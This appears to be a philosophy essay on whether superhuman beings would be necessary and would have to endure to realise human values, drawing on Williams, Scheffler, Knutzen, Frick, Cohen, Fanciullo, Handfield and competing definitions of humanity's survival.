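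Nussbaum's argument would still apply to beings that nothing could harm. But valuing courage doesn't usually make us want dangers to continue. People admire firefighters, and nobody thinks we should leave buildings unsafe so that firefighters can go on being brave. If fires ended, we would lose occasions for courage, but not much that we wanted. Sport is different, because athletes choose their obstacles. Invulnerable beings could do the same, but they could not put themselves in real danger, so a few human achievements, such as a risky first ascent, would be closed to them.

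The philosophers Samuel Scheffler and Niko Kolodny disagree about mortality, the largest human limit. Scheffler says that we should embrace it. According to Blackford, Kolodny responds that we might prefer an endless life even if it would not be a human one. Kolodny asks why we shouldn't "chafe at being confined to the merely human". If many people would still chafe after full reflection, their wish to live beyond human limits would itself be a human value, and no human life could satisfy it.

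### Williams and the human side

Whereas Nussbaum defends particular goods, such as courage and love, Bernard Williams (2006), in *The Human Prejudice*, defends loyalty to human beings as such. Most people once thought that humans had great importance in the scheme of things, while others, perhaps including Bertrand Russell, thought that humans had very little and found this depressing. Williams thinks that both groups are confused, because there is no cosmic point of view from which human activities could be important or unimportant. In his view, they are important to us, and this doesn't depend on their having any cosmic importance.

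According to Williams, "it's a human being" can therefore be a reason by itself. When we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we try to rescue them without first asking how rational or self-aware they are. Critics such as Peter Singer call this attitude speciesism and compare it to racism. Williams replies that racists, when they had to justify themselves, made further claims that were false, for example about intelligence, while people who favour humans usually make no further claim. If they did appeal to language or culture, someone could ask why those matter more than the remarkable abilities of insects, and the answer would again be that language and culture matter to us.

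Utilitarians sometimes try to correct our partiality by imagining an ideal observer who takes on everyone's suffering equally. Williams thinks that doing this even for a few seconds would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who really acted on it would destroy the planet if they could. In his view, we can and should extend our sympathy to animals, but we do so as humans.

He then imagines benevolent aliens who are much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They offer to remove our prejudices painlessly, along with some of our cultural peculiarities. Some people collaborate and others resist in the name of humanity. If the aliens decided that things would never improve here until we were gone, Williams doesn't see how someone who had renounced all special loyalty to humans could be sure that her reluctance to agree wasn't just another prejudice. He says the only question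 left is "Which side are you on?"

If superhuman beings took the place of the aliens, people could refuse to make way for them without being mistaken about what matters to the universe. This removes one argument for creating such beings, that a universe with greater minds would simply be better, whatever anyone cares about. But the necessity claim starts from what humans value. If people want someone to understand the universe and no human can, they have a reason, from their own point of view, to want a greater mind. Williams would say that human values are more than values humans happen to have, because they express our humanity. Curiosity about the universe seems to express our humanity as well as anything does.

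The bioethicist Julian Savulescu published a reply to Williams in 2009, which Grau (2016) answers in *A Sensible Speciesism?*. Savulescu argues that the difference between favouring humans and racism is accidental. Racists could treat race as a basic reason, without making false claims to support it, and their attitude would be no better. He also denies that Williams's opponents need a cosmic point of view. Personists, who hold that being a person matters morally rather than being human, can appeal to qualities that people value, such as rationality, and to the badness of suffering. The university teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* add that someone can judge from a human point of view that humans are not more important than other beings.

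Grau responds that Williams was describing how these attitudes have actually worked, and that a fact about us can be deep even if it could have been otherwise. He also thinks that people who value rationality but not humanity have no firmer foundation for their values than Williams has for his. That seems correct, but it shows only that the two positions are equally well founded. Williams concedes that favouring humans could still be a prejudice even though it differs from racism. Savulescu's point about cosmic importance is also sound, since a person can reject loyalty to the species simply because she cares more about something else.

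Savulescu's best argument uses Williams's own example. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, change the people in the burning building to human beings who are permanently unconscious. The duty to mobilise every resource then seems much less compelling, which suggests that our original reaction depended on assuming that persons were inside. They go on to compare two rescues:

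- If the choice is between a permanently unconscious human and a benevolent alien who is a person, they think we must save the alien.
- If the choice is between a human person and the same alien, they think we may plausibly save the human.

The second case allows for some loyalty to humanity. Pugh and colleagues suggest that this loyalty could be based on humans' shared history of developing the capacities that make them persons. They think it gives only weak reasons, which apply once we have met our stronger duties to all persons. They conclude that such loyalty could at most set limits on enhancement. It would give little reason to oppose longer healthy lives, because ageing destroys much of what we value in being human.

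These cases show whom we should rescue, but not who could complete a scientific theory or whether humans would get what they wanted if an alien completed it.

Williams also warned that the hope of improving humanity until it could justify itself before some higher court is likely to end in self-deception or self-hatred. This is a fair warning about one motive for wanting superhuman beings, but people can have other motives that don't require hating humanity. Blackford cites LeRoy Walters and Julie Gage Palmer, who wrote about genetic enhancement in 1997. They said they were dissatisfied with human violence and wanted to moderate it, without hoping for moral perfection.

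### Jonas against Bloch

Two German-born philosophers, Ernst Bloch and Hans Jonas, disagreed about whether true humanity exists yet. Bloch, a Marxist, wrote in *The Principle of Hope* (1954–59) that "true genesis is not at the beginning but at the end". He summed up his view as "S is not yet P", meaning that the subject, here humanity, has yet to become what it really is. He found signs of this future in daydreams, fairy tales, music and religion, where people imagine a life that no society has yet allowed them.

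In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Hans Jonas argued that true humanity has always existed, and that being human includes both greatness and wretchedness. A creature incapable of evil or failure would not be human, so it could not be the true human being. He concluded that our first duty is to ensure that humanity continues, and that we should act so that the effects of our actions are compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life".

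Jonas is more convincing about people in the past. He argues that if true humanity lies ahead of us, then Socrates, Sappho and everyone else who has lived were only preliminary versions of it. But a person can be completely human even if much of what she wants never happens. A mother whose child died of plague in 1348, for example, wanted a cure that nobody had, and she was no less human for that. Jonas's claim that humanity is already complete doesn't imply that human values have been fully realised, or that humans could ever realise them all.

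Bloch's view doesn't much support the necessity claim either. He expected a different kind of society to free people to become what they could be, and living in it would not require a superhuman brain. A follower of Bloch could think humanity is radically unfinished and still expect ordinary humans to finish it.

### Which goods need human limits

We can test whether a good needs a human limit by imagining the limit gone and asking whether the good could still exist. Growing old with someone, for example, requires ageing. Even if Odysseus had stayed with Calypso forever, he could not have grown old with her. Ageless beings might have companionships that were better in other ways, but those would not be what a couple hopes for when they promise to grow old together.

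Courage does not depend on a human lifespan. A being who could live for a thousand years could still be in danger, and so could still be brave. It is easy to think otherwise because every brave person we have known was going to die within a century or so. Friendship probably does not require human memories or human intelligence either, since beings without them could still care about each other and spend time together.

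Human limits obstruct other goods. For example, no human could completely understand the universe if the true theory were beyond any human brain.

How we classify a good can depend on exactly what people value about it. If a marathon runner wants to cover 26 miles quickly, her human legs limit her. If she wants to finish at the edge of her strength, stronger legs would only mean that she had to run further. If she wants to do what a human body can barely do, she needs a human body.

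## Why the realisation of values might need anyone to continue

The necessity claim requires superhuman beings to last, not just to come into existence. An achievement doesn't need its achievers to survive, but understanding and peace last only as long as somebody has them. Philosophers who think human extinction would be bad have given several reasons why people's values depend on someone living later. Most had ordinary humans in mind, so their arguments may support the continued existence of humans but not of superhuman beings.

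### Doomsday and infertility

In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) uses "afterlife" to mean the survival of other people after one's own death. He asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. He thinks few of us would be indifferent, even though we would never experience the collision, so we must care about more than our own experiences. He also thinks few of us would decide whether to mind by weighing the end of love and friendship against the end of torture and genocide. He expects most of us to feel "profound dismay", partly because everyone and everything we love would be gone. He sees something close to a conceptual connection between valuing a thing and wanting it to be preserved.

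Our present activities might suffer too. On Scheffler's account, valuing something involves believing that it is valuable, being prone to certain emotions about it, thinking those emotions deserved, and treating facts about it as reasons to act. A cancer researcher who knew about the asteroid might lose much of this attitude towards the research, because a cure is probably far off and even one found tomorrow would help people only briefly. Scheffler suggests that a project is especially vulnerable if its success may come only in the distant future, or if its value lies in benefits to many people over a long period. Much political activism and environmental protection is like this. He finds the effect on art and scholarship less clear.

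The asteroid also kills our loved ones, and Scheffler admits that horror at this may hide our other reactions. He therefore uses a second scenario, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which people live out their lives but nobody can have children. They lose interest even in food, sex and nature. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare quotes James's description of "lassitude, depression, ill-defined malaise". Blumenthal-Barby's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values* describes Scheffler's "afterlife conjecture" as the claim that we would stop valuing much of what we do if humanity did not continue after our deaths.

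Susan Wolf, Harry Frankfurt and Seana Shiffrin commented on the lectures. *Valuing the “Afterlife”* (Hiller 2023) reports Wolf's reply that people who learned there would be no later generations could still find value in their lives, and that this would motivate them to live worthwhile ones. A nurse in the last generation could still relieve a patient's pain, and two old friends could still enjoy an evening together. Wolf's reply is convincing for goods like these but less so for cancer research, so she and Scheffler could each be right about part of what we value.

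How people would react is partly an empirical question, and Hiller notes that Frankfurt had a similar concern. A novel is poor evidence of how people would react. Hiller points out that James's characters hoard goods because no younger people will look after them in old age, so ordinary self-interest explains some of the breakdown. People who have spent years working towards a goal also despair when it becomes unreachable, whatever the goal was. Scheffler acknowledges this second point but doubts that it explains everything.

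In 2019, the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare three outcomes that Parfit had described: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills most people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the last two was much greater than the difference between the first two, because only extinction also takes away the future. Most participants thought the difference between the first two was greater. More participants agreed with Parfit when the experimenters drew their attention to the long-term consequences, or described a very good future that extinction would prevent. This fits Scheffler's suspicion that thoughts of the victims crowd out other concerns, but it also suggests that many people don't think much about later generations until someone asks them to.

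### Who would have to come after us

Scheffler also concludes that the coming into existence of people we don't know matters more to us than our own survival. This doesn't follow from his reason, which is that we don't regard it as a catastrophe that everyone now alive will die, but would regard it as one if nobody came after us.

Hiller replies that the infertility scenario contains both losses at once. He compares it to crossing a desert with a basket of apples and oranges and no water. Suppose having both fruits is worth 110, oranges alone 100, and nothing 0. If the apples go bad first, the value falls by 10, and if the oranges go bad next, it falls by 100. But apples alone might also have been worth 100, in which case the oranges seem ten times as valuable only because they went bad second.

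To compare the two values fairly, we would also have to imagine present people living on indefinitely with no successors. Hiller suspects that many people, perhaps most, would prefer this to dying on schedule and leaving successors, though he calls this an armchair conjecture. If they stayed healthy, these people would be posthuman in Bostrom's sense and could finish the cancer research themselves. The researcher needs somebody to continue the work, but those who continue the work could be a series of ordinary generations or one generation with an enormous healthspan.

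Scheffler's scenarios have the same weakness when used as evidence about superhuman beings. An asteroid that destroyed the earth would remove both ordinary humans and any superhuman beings who might have lived here, so we can't tell from our dismay which of them we would miss. Suppose human births stopped, but a society of superhuman beings would continue our science and look after our libraries. This might greatly comfort a physicist, but it wouldn't comfort a cancer researcher if the new beings couldn't get cancer, or someone who hoped her village would keep holding its harvest festival.

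Shiffrin asked whether we want to preserve valuing itself or the things we value. If we want valuing to continue, it is enough that some beings care about things, even if they care about nothing we care about and are no cleverer than we are. Preserving the things we value requires different beings for different things. A festival needs people to hold it, a language needs speakers, and physics needs minds that can understand it.

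We seem to want both the things we value and people who can appreciate them to continue. In *A good exit*, Handfield imagines a meteorite that ends humanity. In one version it also destroys all our art. In the other, the contents of the Uffizi Gallery survive for a time, but one person suffers an extra pain, such as a hard kick in the shins. He finds it very hard to accept that saving the paintings would be worth the kick. Their survival would do little to continue art if nobody would ever see them again.

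If the aim is only to preserve what we already value, ordinary humans are capable enough, because they sustain those things now. Superhuman beings might protect those things better, but that would make such beings useful rather than necessary. Superhuman beings could be necessary for physics only if people wanted it to advance beyond what humans can understand.

How long people must continue also matters. Hiller reports that the philosopher Mark Johnston compared Scheffler's argument to a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays early investors with later investors' money and collapses when no new investors arrive. If each generation's activities are worthwhile only because the next generation's are, the last generation's activities are worthless, and so are those of every earlier generation. Humanity will almost certainly end one day, so nothing anyone does would ever be worthwhile.

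The collapse doesn't happen if projects need to be continued only for a limited period. If each generation needs ten more to follow it, and there are 1,000 in all, only the last ten lose anything. Handfield makes this kind of assumption, following the philosopher Antti Kauppinen. It is more plausible than the alternative, since a researcher whose cure saves people for 5,000 years would hardly call her work pointless because it doesn't save them for 5 million. On this assumption, the beings who realise our values must last a long time but not forever.

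### Unfinished business

In 1978 the philosopher Jonathan Bennett wrote that "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon", because humanity's story has been exciting and includes unfinished long-term endeavours. He didn't think the happiness of possible people gives us any reason to create them, and he regarded his wish for the story to continue as a personal preference that others need not share. In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) tries to turn Bennett's remark into a reason that others could accept.

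1. Humanity has begun some long-term projects that have a goal, so that people can get closer to it.
2. Reaching certain of these goals, or getting closer to them, would be valuable.
3. Humanity has not yet reached them, and extinction would prevent further progress.

Therefore extinction any time soon would be bad in at least this respect.

On this account, only an activity with a goal can be incomplete. Knutzen's main example is science, whose goal is the systematic comprehension of nature. Art has no such goal. After visiting the prehistoric paintings at Lascaux, Picasso reportedly said that we had learned nothing in twelve thousand years. Continuing to make art could have value, which Knutzen calls perpetuation-value, but it makes no sense to ask whether finishing would. Science also has progress-value, the value of getting nearer to a worthwhile end. Scheffler's account is mainly about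 perpetuation. As Knutzen points out, his account would allow culture to stand still indefinitely, except where people happen to value progress.

Premise 2 is needed because incompleteness isn't bad by itself. A climber has no reason to finish a climb merely because she started it, and an unfinished plan to count the blades of grass in a park isn't regrettable. Knutzen also sets aside moral goals such as justice. We ought to make institutions just if there are going to be people, but this gives us no reason to ensure that there are people. The goal of finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might give us such a reason, even though feeding the hungry is more urgent.

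Knutzen explains the importance of scientific progress by its meaning rather than by its effect on people's welfare. Even if a unified theory of physics would not make any future person better off, the prospect that people will find one still seems meaningful. Or suppose that humanity could either last a long time with little cultural development, or last a shorter time and reach its full cultural potential, with the same average welfare. The first future contains more total welfare, but the second seems more meaningful. Knutzen takes such cases to show that meaning and welfare are different values, but doesn't say how much weight each should have.

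Knutzen considers the objection that this makes history like a chain of people holding lights in a pattern that would look beautiful from space if anyone were there to see it. The people in the chain get nothing out of it, so forming the pattern is pointless. Knutzen answers that science is different because people care about understanding nature and can share in a collective achievement, as every runner in a relay team shares in the win. This is a good answer for the scientists, but it is less clear that a project can give meaning to humanity as a whole, and Knutzen leaves open whether the idea of meaning applies beyond individual lives. The necessity claim does not depend on the idea of meaning, because if people value the completion of physics for its own sake, an incomplete physics leaves one of their values unrealised.

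Knutzen also concedes that there may be cognitive limits on "what finite minds like ours can grasp". Suppose that humans can never discover more than 80 percent of the true theory, and that each century they close half of the remaining distance to that limit. They reach 40 percent after one century, 60 after two and 77.5 after five. Even if they last another million years, they can add at most 2.5 percentage points. Superhuman beings would be needed to discover the remaining 20 percent. If there is no limit short of 100 percent, the same argument shows a need only for ordinary people and enough time.

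Knutzen writes of future human beings carrying the baton, but superhuman beings might also count as members of the same relay team. Handfield thinks later achievements benefit us only if they have some cultural continuity with our own, so identical discoveries by unrelated aliens would contribute nothing to our well-being. He doesn't think the achievers must belong to our species, so superhuman beings who learned physics from us and took it further could qualify.

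Knutzen accepts that the argument from progress-value would give no reason to go on if humanity had completed every worthwhile project that has a goal. The argument can therefore explain why superhuman beings might have to exist and last for a while, but not why they should go on living after those projects are complete.

### Humanity's final value

Frick (2017) contrasts two reasons for ensuring that humanity survives in *On the survival of humanity*. One is that, other things being equal, we should maximise the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity has final value, and the appropriate response to that value is to sustain humanity. Fanciullo (2024) explains in *Why prevent human extinction?* that Frick thinks humanity resembles natural wonders, great works of art and cultures in this respect.

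The two reasons have different implications for population size. Suppose everyone is equally happy in two million-year futures, one with a billion people alive at any time and the other with ten billion. If the number of happy lives is what counts, the second future is ten times as good. If we only want humanity to survive because it is valuable, the first may be just as satisfactory. As Mogensen observes, this matches what most people seem to care about, which is that humanity goes on and on, not that it includes as many people as possible.

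Frick's approach appeals to philosophers who accept the intuition of neutrality, that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. But the two are hard to combine. John Broome objects that neutrality is "greedy", meaning that added people can cancel out other good things. Suppose humanity could die out, survive with future lives at wellbeing level 6, or survive with the same lives at level 7. Surviving at 7 is better than surviving at 6, yet according to neutrality, neither is better or worse than dying out. They can't both be exactly as good as dying out, because they would then be exactly as good as each other. So neutrality has to be a looser relation, in which improving the lives from 6 to 7 still doesn't make survival better than extinction. Humanity's final value might be cancelled out in the same way.

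Frick could say that the right response to a valuable thing doesn't depend on ranking whole outcomes. We can have a reason to save a friend without first working out whether the world will be better with her in it. This seems a fair answer to the question of what we have reason to do, but it doesn't establish that survival would make the world better overall.

Neither of Frick's two reasons makes superhuman beings necessary. If humanity has final value because of its intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities, present humans already have them. Something valuable, such as the Grand Canyon, can be worth preserving without becoming greater. The argument from happy lives favours whichever beings get the most welfare from the available resources, superhuman or not.

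### Keeping what already exists

G. A. Cohen defended a more general form of this attitude. In his sense of the word, a conservative has "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something more valuable could take its place. If a museum could exchange a painting worth 10 on some scale for one worth 12, a curator who only wants to maximise value should make the exchange. A conservative curator has a reason to refuse, because she values this painting and not just the beauty it contributes. But that reason can be outweighed, and she might give the painting up if the alternative were worth 100.

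Handfield points out that this differs from valuing long life. A conservative wants to protect a valuable thing from destruction, however long it has existed. Cohen also distinguished two ways of valuing a particular thing. I might want to keep a house because I grew up in it, which is personal valuing, or because it is a fine house in its own right, which is particular valuing. Someone could value humanity both as our own species and as a remarkable thing.

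Cohen's conservatism, applied to humanity, gives us a reason not to let superhuman beings replace us, even if their lives or achievements would be better. Mogensen suggests that conservatives would probably define humanity by mental and physical similarity to people now alive. A gradual change into something radically alien would then count as the loss of humanity. But conservatism is compatible with superhuman beings living alongside us.

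Mogensen notes that Cohen wanted conservatism to treat future valuable things in the same way as existing ones, so once valuable superhuman beings existed, there would be a reason to keep them too. Conservatism gives no reason to create them, but it could support the second half of the necessity claim, that they must continue. Someone could argue that superhuman beings must come into existence to finish what humans can't, and must then continue because they are themselves worth keeping.

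Mogensen has several doubts about whether humanity is a suitable object of this attitude. Cohen limited it to things that are valuable on the whole, and he excluded unjust social arrangements even if they have some valuable features. Humans have unusual gifts, but they are capable of great evil and of indifference to it. Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust it would no longer be "a special tragedy" if humankind ended. Mogensen thinks that if continued human life would contain so much suffering that simply adding up welfare would favour extinction, this is strong evidence that humanity isn't valuable on the whole.

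This argument overlooks that a thing can be valuable on the whole and still have terrible effects. If a beautiful old dam is about to burst, we must sacrifice it to save the town, even though it is valuable. Mogensen's point holds better for suffering inside human lives, which is harder to treat as a mere effect of humanity.

Mogensen's other doubt is that conservatism can also count against humanity. Over the last 500 years, mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians have gone extinct at least as fast as in the five great mass extinctions. At this rate, total losses could become comparable to those of a mass extinction in as little as 300 years. If species and ecosystems have value in their own right, a conservative has a strong reason to protect them from humans. It would be odd to cherish humanity as one valuable species among many while it destroys the others. Still, a conservative who wants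 to keep both can demand that people change how they live. Conservatives would have to choose between humanity and other species only if humans couldn't stop destroying them, and it isn't obvious from human abilities that they can't.

### Weighing humanity against bad lives

Fanciullo objects to every view on which humanity's survival has some value beyond the welfare of future people, including Frick's. He says such views sound attractive until the extra value must be weighed against bad lives. He thinks everyone should agree that extinction would be better than an endless series of miserable generations. He also expects most people to prefer extinction to a future in which every life is just barely not worth living, but survival if every life is just barely worth living. Between these last two futures there is a long series of others, each differing from the next in the quality of one person's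 life.

Suppose there will be 1,000 future people, and each life is worth either +1 or −1. If k of the lives are bad, total welfare is 1,000 − 2k. Someone who counts only welfare will prefer survival whenever k is less than 500. If humanity's survival has an extra value V, survival is better whenever 1,000 − 2k + V is greater than 0, which means k is less than 500 + V/2. With V = 100, survival is better than extinction with up to 549 bad lives, equally good with 550, and worse with more.

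Fanciullo argues that defenders of the extra value have no good account of where the change occurs. If the extra value disappears as soon as total welfare becomes negative, it decides between survival and extinction only when total welfare is exactly zero, and he concludes that it must be tiny. If it instead outweighs some negative welfare, its defenders must choose a value for V, and he sees no principled way to choose one.

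They could also deny that the comparison is precise. Neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius, but one more great paper by Einstein wouldn't have made him the greater, so they weren't exactly equal either. Survival and extinction might be imprecisely equal in the same way across a range of futures. Fanciullo replies that this range must also end, at the first future that is definitely worse than extinction, and that its end would be just as arbitrary.

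In his argument about the first option, he confuses the size of a value with how often it breaks a tie. Suppose that humanity's extra value is 100 if total welfare isn't negative, and that the welfare of future people will come to 50. Survival is better than extinction on both views, but it is worth 150 with the extra value and only 50 without it, so the view that includes the extra value could justify three times as large a sacrifice to prevent extinction. The real problem with this option is that one slightly worse life can wipe out all 100 units of extra value by pushing total welfare just below zero. A defender could avoid this sudden drop by letting the extra value increase gradually with how well people live. That would suit Frick, who says we should want humanity to survive "in a flourishing state".

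The charge of arbitrariness is also weaker than it looks. Nobody can say exactly how much pain a good friendship makes up for, but we don't conclude that friendship has no value apart from pleasure. People who count only welfare face the same difficulty within a single life, because they have to decide whether a life with chronic illness and a happy marriage is worth +1 or −1. Fanciullo's examples start with that number already assigned.

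Fanciullo says he hasn't shown the rival views to be false, only that we lack a principled way to work out what they imply. This is a practical difficulty for anyone who wants superhuman beings to complete human projects. If the minds that could finish physics would all have wretched lives, we would need to know how much misery a complete physics is worth, and no philosopher discussed here offers a way to work that out.

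### A good exit

Handfield considers how our species should end, given that it can't last forever. The stars will burn out, and eventually there will not be enough usable energy for life. We therefore have to compare extinction now with extinction later. He sees no value in lasting longer for its own sake. He compares a population the size of New York's that lasts a short time with one the size of Swindon's that lasts much longer. Each life in one has an equally good counterpart in the other, and he finds no reason to prefer either history.

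A good exit would still involve loss. Some generation has to be the last, and its unfinished projects will stop with it. In Handfield's model, the well-being of generation i is

w_i(n) = p_i + s_i(n)

where n is the number of generations there will ever be. The private goods p_i are those that the generation produces and enjoys itself. The shared goods s_i(n) come from later generations carrying on its projects.

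For example, suppose the present generation has private goods of 5 and would get shared goods of 3 if another generation followed, raising its well-being to 8. But suppose conditions have become so harsh that the next generation would have private goods of −6 and no successors of its own. Its members' lives would be wretched, and Handfield assumes that it is better for such a generation not to exist. The present generation then has a strong reason to have children, for the sake of its own projects, and an impartial reason not to. The next generation, if it existed, would be tempted to have children for the same reason.

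Handfield thinks this conflict is almost certain to arise if humanity lasts long enough. The Sun will become a red giant in about five billion years, and the Earth will be too hot for life long before that. Any other solar system that people settle will eventually become hostile too. He doesn't claim that the conflict is near. A bad century, or ten bad generations, would not be enough to create it, because later people might recover and flourish.

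Achievement gives only a qualified reason to delay humanity's end. Handfield thinks the most plausible version of the view that progress matters is close to maximax, since it values a higher peak. If dwindling resources meant that humanity could never exceed the level it had reached, this view would give no further reason to continue.

Superhuman beings might reach a higher peak with the same resources if the limit came from human minds, but not if the resources had run out. They might also need less time. Beings who worked a hundred times as fast could finish in a century a project that would take humans 10,000 years, so for goals that can be reached, greater ability reduces how long anyone has to last. It doesn't do this for ongoing values like peace or friendship.

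## What would have to survive for humanity to survive

Peace and friendship can last only if someone continues to have them, and most people would probably say that should be humanity. Philosophers define "humanity" in several ways, so the same future could count as humanity's survival on one definition and its extinction on another.

### Five definitions

Each of these definitions completes the sentence "Humanity exists at a given time if and only if, at that time, there is ...".

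1. The species definition: at least one living member of *Homo sapiens*.
2. Bostrom's definition: intelligent life that originated on Earth.
3. Ord's definition: at least one human, or at least one moral agent of a new kind that humans have given rise to.
4. The capacities definition: at least one being with the capacities that Frick thinks make humanity special, whatever its body and origin.
5. Finneron-Burns's definition: human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing.

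The species definition is close to the dictionary definition, and it makes extinction easy to identify. Humanity dies out when the last member of the species dies.

Ord defines a moral agent as a being that can respond to moral reasons and arguments. He says he speaks of humans only because we know of no other moral agents.

Frick lists language, rational thought, moral sensitivity, art, science and a sense of history as what he finds special about humanity, but he doesn't propose the capacities definition himself. Finneron-Burns considers what would follow if we defined humanity by such abilities and achievements, and then rejects the idea.

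Three of these definitions count some non-humans as part of humanity, but they differ on which ones. Suppose humans died out and, fifty million years later, raccoons evolved into creatures that wrote novels and held trials. Bostrom's wording would include them as intelligent life from Earth, although he may not have meant it to. Ord's definition excludes them because humans did not give rise to them. The capacities definition includes them, and even includes novelists on a distant planet who have never had any connection with us. If such beings lived 100 million years ago, humanity would be older than humans, which is absurd. Anyone who defines humanity by its capacities should therefore add that those capacities must come, in some way, from us.

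### Seven cases

Finneron-Burns devised the first three of these cases and takes the fourth from Frick.

- **Last couple.** A catastrophe leaves one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but can't rebuild the population.
- **Virus.** An infection takes away everyone's ability to reason. People live on without complex language, art or science.
- **Universal misery.** Every human life is wretched, perhaps because of a climate catastrophe or a totalitarian world government.
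- **Disconnected generations.** People continue to exist, but no generation knows that earlier ones ever lived, so each starts from scratch.
- **Uploads.** Everyone's mind moves into a computer, with its memories, skills, values and consciousness intact, and no human bodies remain.
- **Gradual evolution.** Natural selection slowly turns *Homo sapiens* into another species that can still talk, reason and act morally.
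- **Enhanced descendants.** Technology gives our descendants far greater capacities than ours. They can no longer have children with ordinary humans, and the last ordinary humans die.

In the table, an asterisk marks a verdict that a philosopher has stated when proposing or applying the definition. The other verdicts are inferences from the wording. "Unclear" means that the wording supports both answers.

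| Case | Species | Bostrom's definition | Ord's definition | Capacities | Bodies, reason, culture and flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last couple | survives* | survives | survives | unclear | ends* |
| Virus | survives* | ends | unclear | ends* | ends* |
| Universal misery | survives* | survives | survives | survives | ends* |
| Disconnected generations | survives* | survives | survives | partly lost* | unclear |
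| Uploads | ends* | survives* | survives* | survives* | ends* |
| Gradual evolution | ends* | survives | survives | survives | unclear |
| Enhanced descendants | ends* | survives | survives | survives | unclear |

### The disputed verdicts

Finneron-Burns accepts that the species has not died out while the last couple live, and that someone who adds up happiness would prefer two good lives to none. But she suspects that most of us would ask what the point was, and she concludes that humanity is over. She cites Bostrom, who counts a future in which a small population "ekes out a miserable existence" as an existential catastrophe. This is weak support, because an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense need not involve extinction, so he can call the couple's situation terrible and still say that they are what remains of humanity.

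The capacities definition doesn't settle whether humanity survives in the couple, because some capacities belong to individuals and others to societies. The man and woman can talk, reason and sing. They can't run a particle accelerator, and if finding food takes up all their time, they may not produce much art either. Humanity survives in them if being able to do such things in better conditions is enough.

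Finneron-Burns also asks how many people make up humanity, and compares this to asking how many grains of sand make a heap. She treats the lack of an answer as evidence that "human beings collectively" is not a very useful definition. But most useful words are vague. Nobody knows exactly how many trees make a forest, yet we can still tell a forest from a desert. Her own definition is even vaguer, since it requires enough people, enough culture and enough flourishing.

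The virus raises a difficulty for Ord. Its victims would still be human, so his definition seems to include them. But he cares about humans because they respond to moral reasons, and the victims no longer could. He fears that if we fail, the push towards what is best or just will vanish from the world, as it would here. He would presumably regard the virus as an existential catastrophe, whether or not he called it extinction.

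On Bostrom's definition, whether humanity would survive the virus depends on how clever life must be to count as intelligent. The standard must be higher than a chimpanzee's intelligence. Otherwise chimpanzees would already count as humanity, and humanity would survive our extinction as long as they did. People with the virus might still be as clever as chimpanzees, but they would fall below the standard.

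The argument about universal misery rests on Ord's remark that extinction would leave "a world bereft of human flourishing". Finneron-Burns takes this to suggest that Ord considers flourishing an essential part of humanity. But extinction would end flourishing whether or not it is essential, just as a fire that destroys a house destroys its kitchen, though a house without a kitchen can still be a house. So we can't tell from the remark whether people who don't flourish are part of humanity.

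Frick says that the species would survive in the disconnected generations, but that "a lot of what we mean by 'humanity' is lost". Each generation could have language, reason and music, but little sense of history, and its science would have to fit into one lifetime. This loss is a matter of degree, though. A man who loses most of his memories loses much of himself and is still alive. On Finneron-Burns's definition, humanity's survival depends on whether a culture that begins again every few decades counts as culture. She suggests that these generations lack a connection to the people who lived before them and those who will live after them.

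Disconnected generations like those in Frick's example would also limit what ordinary humans can do. Kant's answer to the shortness of life was that each generation passes on what it has learned. If generations pass on nothing, a project that takes 500 years is beyond ordinary humans, however many there are, though a single being who lived for 1,000 years could still finish it. Ordinary humans can therefore replace a long-lived being only if their generations stay connected, as they do in the real world.

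Finneron-Burns writes that a species that gradually evolved from ours would probably have higher capacities than we do. She presumes that most scholars of existential risk would neither call this the extinction of humanity nor regret it. But evolution doesn't guarantee higher capacities, because it favours whatever leaves more offspring. She also mentions Bostrom's scenario in which people evolve to be very numerous and unintelligent. Under most of the definitions, the verdict on that scenario would be the same as for the virus.

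Her definition is hard to apply to evolution because of the phrase "human bodies". Biologists call every member of the genus *Homo* human, so a new species of *Homo* would have human bodies. But she leaves out machines and aliens because they are not part of our species, and that reason would exclude the new species too. There would also be no moment at which humanity ended. If the change took 500,000 years, it would span 20,000 generations of 25 years each, and no mother would belong to a different species from her child.

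Much the same is true of enhanced descendants. A woman who stays healthy for 300 years seems to have a human body, but a creature with gills and a partly electronic brain may not. Bostrom says that if our species evolved or modified itself until it was no longer *Homo sapiens*, this "need not be in any sense a catastrophe" and might be very desirable, depending on what we became. Since he regards the early extinction of humanity as a catastrophe, he must think that humanity can survive such a change.

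### Definitions that already contain a view of value

Finneron-Burns says these disagreements arise because philosophers build their reasons for valuing humanity into their definitions of it. Bostrom doesn't define humanity by species because he sees no reason to suppose that the biological concept "tracks what we have reason to value". Ord values moral agency, and his definition includes new moral agents. Finneron-Burns doesn't think defining humanity this way is necessarily a mistake, and she defends her own definition partly by saying that it reflects what many people find valuable about humans.

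The choice of definition affects what we should try to preserve. *Homo sapiens* will almost certainly die out one day. Finneron-Burns points out that if humanity is really a set of abilities and achievements, perhaps we should worry less about delaying that day and work instead on conscious machines or uploads that could carry on our science and art. On the species definition, humanity would not survive through such successors.

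Her diagnosis seems right, but it is also a reason to be wary of such definitions. If humanity is by definition valuable, nobody can coherently say that humanity exists and isn't worth preserving. Schopenhauer thought that human life was an endless cycle of need and boredom. If only flourishing people make up humanity, he ought to have concluded that humanity had never existed. But he thought that it did exist and that this was unfortunate, and a definition should allow him to say so even if he was wrong.

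Confusing humanity with human beings can also affect arguments about population. Frick holds that humanity has final value, and that cherishing or protecting a valuable thing doesn't commit us to wanting more instances of it. Finneron-Burns replies that there can't be more instances of humanity, because even groups of humans on different planets would together be one humanity, so he must mean human beings. But then we could respect the value of human beings without creating any more of them, and humanity would die out. Frick told her that he doesn't intend this conclusion.

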